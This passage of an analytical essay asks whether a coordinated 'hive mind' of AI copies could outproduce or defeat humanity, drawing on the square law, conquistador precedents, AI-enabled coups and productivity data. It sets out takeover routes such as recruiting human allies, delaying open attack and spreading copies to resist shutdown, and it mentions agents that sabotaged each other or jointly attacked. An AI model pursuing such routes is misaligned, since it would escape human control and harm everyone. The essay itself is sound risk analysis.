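An AI that could learn very quickly on the job might not need to practise beforehand. Reed answers that its developers couldn't tell which way of learning was best without testing on a wide range of real problems. This answer is the weakest part of his case, because people learn new games using general learning habits they acquired elsewhere, and an AI might need only some real problems to develop such habits. Reed warns that he makes "bombastic claims", and he says his view of what data AI companies have is partly a guess.

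His argument also applies much less to copies already working throughout the economy. If a million copies each spend a week negotiating contracts, they get over 19,000 years of practice between them, and merged copies could all benefit from it. So if skill comes from contact with real problems, pooling what copies learn is more valuable than it would be if they could work everything out in a data centre. But some lessons take time however many copies there are. Nobody can know for certain whether a ten-year lease was a good idea until several years have passed, and signing a million leases on the same day wouldn't shorten that time.

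### The projects nobody starts

These limits all concern things that coordination can't do. The bound of 1/(1 − c) has a different weakness. It counts only the effort people spend on projects they carry out, so it leaves out the projects they give up on or never think of because coordination is too hard.

*Coordination as a Scarce Resource* gives two everyday examples of poor coordination. In one, a car dealership's marketing department advertises particular cars, but the salespeople don't know which ones, so they are confused when a customer calls about one. The two departments don't sit near each other or talk much, though neither is hiding anything. In the other example, biologists with large amounts of data struggle with problems that probably resemble ones econometricians have already solved, and the econometricians would probably be happy to help. A survey of how biologists spend their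 time would show no hours lost to coordinating with econometricians, because the two groups never meet.

The losses from distrust can be just as hard to see in records of how people spend their time. Two countries may both keep building weapons because neither trusts the other to stop. With the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each then gets 1 instead of 3, even though they may spend no time negotiating. If a treaty fails after ten years of talks, the diplomats' salaries are a visible cost, but they are tiny compared with the value of the treaty.

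Suppose there are 100 possible projects, each worth $10 million before the cost of coordination, which is spread evenly between zero and $40 million. People will attempt only the 25 projects where coordination costs less than $10 million. Removing that cost would raise total gains eightfold, from $125 million to $1 billion, because all 100 projects would become worth doing. An economist who studied only the 25 attempted projects would underestimate this increase. Coordination uses up half their value on average, so the economist would conclude that removing the cost could at most double the gains.

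| | Projects attempted | Average gain after coordination | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly coordination | 25 | $5 million | $125 million |
| Free coordination | 100 | $10 million | $1,000 million |

This is a serious objection to the bound, because we may learn very little about how much Google loses to poor coordination from knowing that 15% of its staff are middle managers. But the example also assumes enough engineers, steel and customers for all 100 projects. If there is only enough steel for 40, the gain is 3.2-fold, and steel becomes the limit on output.

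A hive mind could resolve coordination problems among its own copies, so the dealership and the biologists' problem are good examples of what it might gain. But treaties usually fail because the parties want different things, and the copies would face the same difficulty with any government, supplier or rival outside the group. For example, a company of perfectly coordinated copies would still need planning permission to build a factory.

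Other groups might also get better at coordinating. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that near-term AI could help people find deals that benefit everyone, work through disagreements and hold each other to their promises. One reason is that AI can process what many parties want in a complicated negotiation. Another is that rivals could show sensitive information to a secure AI system without showing it to each other. If this works, some projects that nobody starts now would go ahead without a hive mind, and the hive mind's advantage would be smaller.

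Differences between companies offer some evidence that organisation matters. Hayek remarked that companies with the same technical facilities produce at widely different costs, and that an inefficient manager can easily waste whatever makes a business profitable. Branwen notes that large efficiency differences between companies last a long time. If equipment were the main limit, companies with the same equipment should perform about equally well. But a well-run company may have better judgement as well as better coordination, and neither writer separates the two. If most of the difference comes from judgement, a company would gain more from copying a good manager once than from making its managers agree.

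### Much more code, slightly more software

Programming allows a more direct test of what limits output, because AI has made writing code much easier while people still do much of the rest of the job. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool they studied: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

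| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers who used AI produced over 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. The gains shrank at every stage, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the work people still have to do after the code exists, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. The developers chose whether to use AI, so the comparison is less reliable than an experiment, although the researchers checked it in several ways. They relied mostly on public projects and could measure quality only indirectly.

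Their model gives a bound much like the earlier one. Suppose the output of one stage becomes unlimited while the effort people put into the next stage stays the same. Let θ be the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises for each 1% increase in what it receives, and let σ measure how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, the next stage's output can rise by a factor of at most

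(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)).

When σ is ½, this limit equals 1/(1 − θ), which has the same form as the bound on free coordination. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, meaning that more code is a poor substitute for more reviewing. This lowers the limit to the cube root of 1/(1 − θ). With a θ of 0.3, an infinite supply of code would raise the next stage's output by 13%, compared with 43% when σ is ½. The formula doesn't account for people moving the time they save on writing code into reviewing it, which could raise output further.

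The tools sped up writing code, but the agents' extra code did little, partly because coordination still held developers back. Demirer and colleagues list review, coordination and design decisions among the work people must do to turn code into finished software, but their data can't separate the effects of each. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) also interprets their results as showing that the bottleneck moves from writing code to reviewing, integrating and releasing it. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites research in which open-source projects that used an AI assistant received more contributions but also needed more coordination.

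Interviews with people who build AI agents for software work suggest the same. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one interviewee says that AI makes individuals look faster but that "individual speed can slow down the entire project team", because others have to review and maintain what they produce. Another interviewee's organisation went from about 4 million lines of AI-generated code a year to a projected 15 million a month, 45 times the rate, and he couldn't say what the extra code was worth.

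Copies that reviewed and combined each other's work well could therefore raise the number of releases by much more than 30%. This is probably the best evidence for a coordination advantage, although it concerns people using AI tools, not groups of copies. Copies also tend to miss the same mistakes, so agreement among them isn't enough to make their reviews reliable.

Releasing more software doesn't necessarily increase its use. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new applications has risen since the middle of 2025 in most of them, sharply in some. But the total use of new applications in their first three months hasn't risen in any, and a larger share now have hardly any users. The new applications may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them. Better coordination among the programmers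 wouldn't help much in either case, because the developers would need better ideas in the first and more time in the second.

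## Could better coordination be decisive against humanity as a whole?

Better coordination could be decisive in a conflict even if it adds little to output, because the winner only has to be stronger than its opponents. The strength a hive mind would need depends partly on whether people fight it together or separately.

### One force against three groups

Suppose 1,000 united fighters face three groups of 500, and all the fighters are equally skilled and well armed. The three groups win if they attack together, but if they attack one after another, the united force beats all three and has 500 fighters left.

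These results follow from the square law, which comes from the engineer Frederick Lanchester's *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). The law applies when every fighter can aim at any enemy, so that a side's losses per minute are proportional to the number of enemies still shooting at it. If x and y are the numbers of fighters left on the two sides, and a is the rate at which one fighter hits enemies, then

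dx/dt = −ay and dy/dt = −ax.

Multiplying the first equation by x and the second by y gives −axy on the right in both cases, so x² and y² fall at the same rate and x² − y² never changes. When the smaller side has nobody left, the larger side has √(x₀² − y₀²) fighters, where x₀ and y₀ are the starting numbers.

| Fight | United force before | Opponents | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1,000 | 500 | 866 of the united force |
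| Second group | 866 | 500 | 707 of the united force |
| Third group | 707 | 500 | 500 of the united force |
| All three groups at once | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,118 opponents |

Each group of size m takes m² off the square of the united force's number, N. The united force can therefore beat k groups as long as km² is less than N². Those groups have km members in total, and dividing both sides by m gives

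km < N²/m = N × (N/m).

So a united force of N fighters can defeat up to N/m times its own number if its opponents are divided into groups of m. A force of 1,000 can defeat up to 2,000 opponents in groups of 500, or up to 10,000 in groups of 100.

The members of a hive mind might also be better or worse fighters than their opponents. Let q be how many times as effective each of them is, let R be the opponents' total number divided by the hive mind's, and let k be the number of equal groups in which they fight. The hive mind then wins if

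q > R²/k.

The table shows how effective each member has to be.

| Opponents' total number | One united group | 10 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the hive mind's | 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 10 times | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 times | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

This model strongly favours a united force. It assumes that nobody retreats, surrenders or gets reinforcements, that the groups wait their turn, and that everybody can fight at once. The Airminded blog post *The air strategist as business guru* (2006) explains that soldiers with hand weapons must wait until they are next to an enemy, so an army's strength rises only in proportion to its numbers. In that case, the 1,000 would lose 500 fighters against the first group and the rest against the second, and the third group would win without a fight. Air battles from the Second World War and the Korean War don't fit the square law either.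 Major-General David Henderson, who wrote the preface to Lanchester's book, called the law "a most valuable contribution to the art of war" but warned that war involves too much chance for exact rules.

Even within the model, the united force loses its advantage if two of the three opposing groups combine in time. It has 866 fighters left after beating the first group. If the other two groups combine then, their 1,000 fighters win with 500 left. If they wait until the second group has also lost, the last 500 fighters face 707 and lose. Enough people would therefore have to unite against a hive mind in time, but not everyone would have to.

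### A war that only one side can afford

In Lanchester's model, both sides fight until one is wiped out. Most people would give up long before that, but Shulman thought a superorganism might accept enormous losses.

He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one populated by superorganisms and the other by individuals who care about their own survival. Whichever power strikes first will destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. For the individuals, this would be a disaster. If they value an ordinary life at 1 and death at 0, the attack would be worth the risk only if victory made a survivor's life more than ten times as good. For a superorganism, losing 90% of its members would be no worse than the deletions it carries out every day, since it could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and fill it with copies.

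If this is right, the threat of mass casualties would not deter a superorganism. But this advantage comes from its members' shared aims and doesn't require them to coordinate their actions well. The example also assumes that the superorganism can rebuild. A saved file is enough to restore a copy but not a chip factory or a power station, and an enemy that understood this would target the factories and power stations. The superorganism would also be very weak after the war. Under the square law, a force that has lost 90% of its fighters has 1% of its former strength, so any third power could easily defeat it. Shulman's attack therefore makes sense when there are only two powers but makes little sense when there are ten.

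### From treaties to a single world power

Shulman's other route to world power doesn't require a war. Suppose two countries distrust each other and each has a government of copies from its own superorganism. Both want to ban a dangerous technology, but neither can be sure the other will comply, and neither wants to admit foreign inspectors who could also spy.

Shulman proposes joint inspection teams with copies from both lineages. The copies would run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and they could all examine what its sensors record. Any member could independently alert the world to a violation. Their messages would be public, and short to make codes harder to hide. The operators would also regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state, which would erase any military secrets they had seen. A country could therefore let the team search everywhere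 without helping a future enemy.

More lineages could join until the arrangement governed the whole world. Bostrom calls such a power a singleton, which *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on his sixth chapter, defines as internally coordinated and without opponents. Shulman thinks emulations would have a strong reason to create one, because unrestrained competition would pressure each lineage to make risky changes to its own minds to avoid falling behind.

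This is a good answer to the suggestion that rival superorganisms would keep each other in check, because they could stop being rivals without sharing the same aims. But inspectors can only check whether the parties are keeping an agreement. The parties still have to agree on terms, and being made of copies doesn't make two lineages want the same terms. The scheme also depends on controlling the inspectors' communications, which OpenAI failed to do with its agents in the Hugging Face incident. If these problems can be solved, human governments could also use AI inspectors with erasable memories.

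According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom believed that a singleton with no more than human intelligence could eventually take over much of the accessible universe if it was patient and careful about risks to its own existence. However, this assumes that it has already dealt with all its opponents. Bostrom also lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control in the first place: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Coordination isn't on the list, though it could contribute to several of the skills that are.

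### Five hundred Spaniards and their allies

A group may be able to take over without being stronger than everyone else combined. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo draws this lesson from three conquests in the early sixteenth century.

| Commander | His own troops | What he took |
|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | About 500 at first, about 1,000 at the end | The Aztec empire, with several million people |
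| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at first | The larger Inca empire |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean |

Kokotajlo argues that these commanders had somewhat, but not overwhelmingly, better technology, strategy and diplomacy than their opponents. He concludes that an AI with a similar advantage might take over, and that it could do so by advising one group of people in a fight against another until it was effectively in charge.

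The conquerors won despite conflicts on their own side. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army that had come to arrest him, Pizarro fought a civil war against other conquistadors, and rivals at home had Afonso demoted. Kokotajlo finds this astonishing and says they were presumably "united in the ways that mattered". He expects that competing AIs could conquer the world in the same way. If he is right, AIs may not need a hive mind's perfect unity to do so, and people can't count on conflicts between AIs to save them.

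Their opponents' divisions seem to have mattered much more. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest of the Aztec empire would have been impossible without native allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the empire for decades. They contributed tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, shelter and knowledge of the country. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés attacked the capital with 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spanish made up about 1% of his army or less. Without allies, each Spaniard would have had to match at least 80 Aztec warriors, even if an army's strength rose only in proportion to its numbers.

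The Tlaxcaltecs had fought the Spanish at first, and Carballo explains why joining them could have seemed reasonable. In central Mexico, a victorious city usually taxed the cities it had defeated but didn't try to control their politics or religion directly. Spain was building a different kind of empire, and its allies didn't get the outcome they expected. People who made a deal with a hive mind could make the same mistake by assuming it would rule as earlier powers had.

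The conquerors were also better at passing on what they had learned. Kokotajlo reports in a follow-up, *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, that Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing about what had happened to the Aztecs. Pizarro then took the Inca emperor hostage, much as Cortés had done in Mexico. What he learned from Cortés gave him an advantage, and merged copies could share such lessons on a far larger scale. A modern government would be much harder to surprise in this way, because it would hear within minutes that another country had been attacked.

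Readers of Kokotajlo's first post objected that European diseases explain the conquests better than cunning or technology. He replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success and that smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. After reading a nineteenth-century history of the two American conquests, he judged that Cortés would have had at least a 10% chance of winning without the disease, and possibly more than 50%. He had written down his predictions beforehand, but he marked them himself and relied on a single old book, so this is weak evidence. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, from a history textbook, says historians have emphasised a combination of factors, including the conquistadors' boldness, their firepower and horses, and divisions within the empires.

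Disunity can also protect people. A commenter on the follow-up points out that the Spanish were much less successful against the Maya, who were more fragmented and therefore more resilient. Pizarro could give orders to the Incas through their captive emperor, but nobody could have surrendered on behalf of all the Maya. The commenter adds that the Portuguese won only some disputed territory at the edges of Asia and achieved almost nothing in China or Japan. A fragmented society is thus easier to recruit allies from but harder to take over all at once. A hive mind with a central memory could have the Incas' weakness, since an enemy that altered that memory would affect every copy that relied on it.

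### Organised people against individuals

Organised groups also outperform individuals in peacetime, and a hive mind might have the same kind of advantage over a government that a government has over one person. AI Impacts collected studies that compare groups with individuals, mostly at small tasks such as puzzles, mazes and guessing weights, and groups usually did better. In a 1932 study by Shaw, groups of four solved logic and word problems much more often than individuals did. On the two problems that nobody solved, the groups still rejected many wrong suggestions, and the objection usually came from someone other than the proposer. Copies might be worse at catching errors this way, because a copy that hears a bad suggestion is likely to share the mistake behind it.

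A 2010 study gives some support to the idea that coordination matters more than ability. It found that a group's results on different tasks were correlated with each other, and were related more to how well its members coordinated than to their average or highest intelligence. But bigger groups were not always better. In a 1952 study of games like twenty questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

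A hive mind would face humans organised into governments, companies and armies. But one commenter argues that even large corporations are far from superintelligent because they make obvious mistakes. Their share prices often rise when they dismiss a chief executive, which suggests that investors saw the problem before the company acted. A well-coordinated group could therefore outperform corporations by a wide margin, though it would need better judgement as well as better coordination.

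Greater ability doesn't always bring proportionately greater power either. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis making this objection to Bostrom, who attributes humanity's power to a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. The same doubt applies to coordination, since ants coordinate very well but do not rule the world.

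### What could keep a hive mind from winning

The most obvious obstacle is another hive mind. Several companies and countries could each run millions of copies of their own models, and Hanson expected groups with shared values to be larger than they are now, but not for one group to cover the world. Suppose one hive mind has 30% of the world's fighters, and all fighters are equally effective. If everybody else unites against it, it has (30/70)², or about 18%, of their combined strength under the square law. But this protects people only if the other hive minds side with them. Two hive minds might prefer to divide the world between themselves, and Shulman's inspection teams would help them keep to the deal.

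People could also run copies of the same model. If one government can use a million copies to plan its defence, its neighbour can too, and neither gains a coordination advantage over the other. This balance may fail if the model's developer keeps the best version for itself or if the neighbour can't afford as many copies.

A more serious problem arises if the copies have aims of their own. A hundred governments that rely on the same model have one defender, though they may think they have a hundred. It is uncertain whether the copies would cooperate across borders. Anthropic's three agents sabotaged each other when their instructions conflicted, while hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together on an attack that suited them all. If governments used different models, a conspiracy would at least require those models to cooperate with each other, which the Hugging Face incident suggests is possible.

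Hardware is a problem the conquistadors didn't have. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post notes that before guns, an invading army could get everything it needed from the enemy's countryside. A hive mind needs chips, electricity, cooling and repairs, and at present it depends on people for all of them. It can copy its files as often as it likes, but its hardware limits how many copies can run at once. An electricity company could therefore stop a million copies by cutting their power, without outsmarting or outnumbering them.

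This helps only if people know that they are supplying an enemy and are willing to stop. If a hive mind did useful work, its owners would pay for its electricity, and switching it off could become very disruptive once hospitals and banks relied on it. It could also spread its copies over many countries, so that no single government could turn them all off. It would still need people's cooperation until machines it controlled could run the power stations and make new chips. Building those machines would take time however well the copies coordinated, because production has physical limits.

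A threat can also bring people together. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany as allies despite deep mutual distrust. But the Tlaxcaltecs saw the Aztecs as the greater threat and sided with the Spanish. A hive mind with any diplomatic skill would offer some countries protection from others, and could avoid an open attack until it was too late for them to unite. The faster it could act, the less time they would have to respond. People are more likely to join forces against it if they recognise the danger early and have already agreed on what to do.

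### The people a ruler needs

A hive mind would face fewer of these obstacles if it took over a state from within, or helped someone else do so. Tom Davidson and his co-authors discuss this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Rulers have always needed many soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate with them, and those people could refuse. If copies can do their jobs, a ruler no longer needs their cooperation.

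Suppose a coup needs the help of 20 commanders, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The probability that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one model replace them, and the model also has a 10% chance of refusing but all its copies make the same choice, the probability that all 20 obey rises to 90%. Each copy is as likely to refuse as a human commander was, so the increase comes entirely from the copies making the same choice.

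The same similarity would protect people if developers managed to train the model to refuse such orders reliably. A patient plotter who might find 20 willing officers in a human army of thousands would then find none in an army of copies. Much would therefore depend on how well somebody had tested one model, and on whether the plotter could secretly change it.

Copies could also make it harder to remove a ruler afterwards. Shulman imagined a state that assigned a loyal copy to watch each of its other residents. He pointed out that such a state could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or become a permanent totalitarian regime. A human secret police could not watch everyone this closely, because half the population would have to be officers, and somebody would have to watch them too.

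Someone who used AI systems to stage a coup might not stay in control. A reply in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that he would have to trust the systems to seize power for him. He could hardly ask people to supervise them, because most people would oppose the coup. If the systems had aims of their own, he would have made it very easy for them to take power instead. Whether he or the systems ended up in control, everyone else would have lost the check on power.

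This argument requires AI systems that can replace nearly all the people whose refusal matters. A ruler with a million perfect administrators but no robots would still need soldiers, electricians and truck drivers. A takeover of one country would also leave the others free to respond. It could become decisive against humanity as a whole if that country was already much stronger than the others, or grew too quickly for them to catch up.

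### What each conclusion requires

To defeat humanity, a hive mind must secure its hardware and electricity, prevent its opponents from uniting in time, and beat, win over or outlast any comparable hive mind. People need only one of these obstacles to be strong enough to stop it, but at least one must hold for as long as such hive minds exist. Control over electricity might protect people for ten years and then fail when robots can run the power stations.

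Even if a hive mind won, coordination might not be the reason. If its opponents have three times its numbers, the formula above implies that coordination decides the outcome only when each copy is between 0.9 and 9 times as effective as a person. Above that range, the hive mind wins even if people unite, and below it, the hive mind loses even to ten separate groups. Copies four times as effective as a person, for example, would beat ten separate groups but lose to a united humanity.
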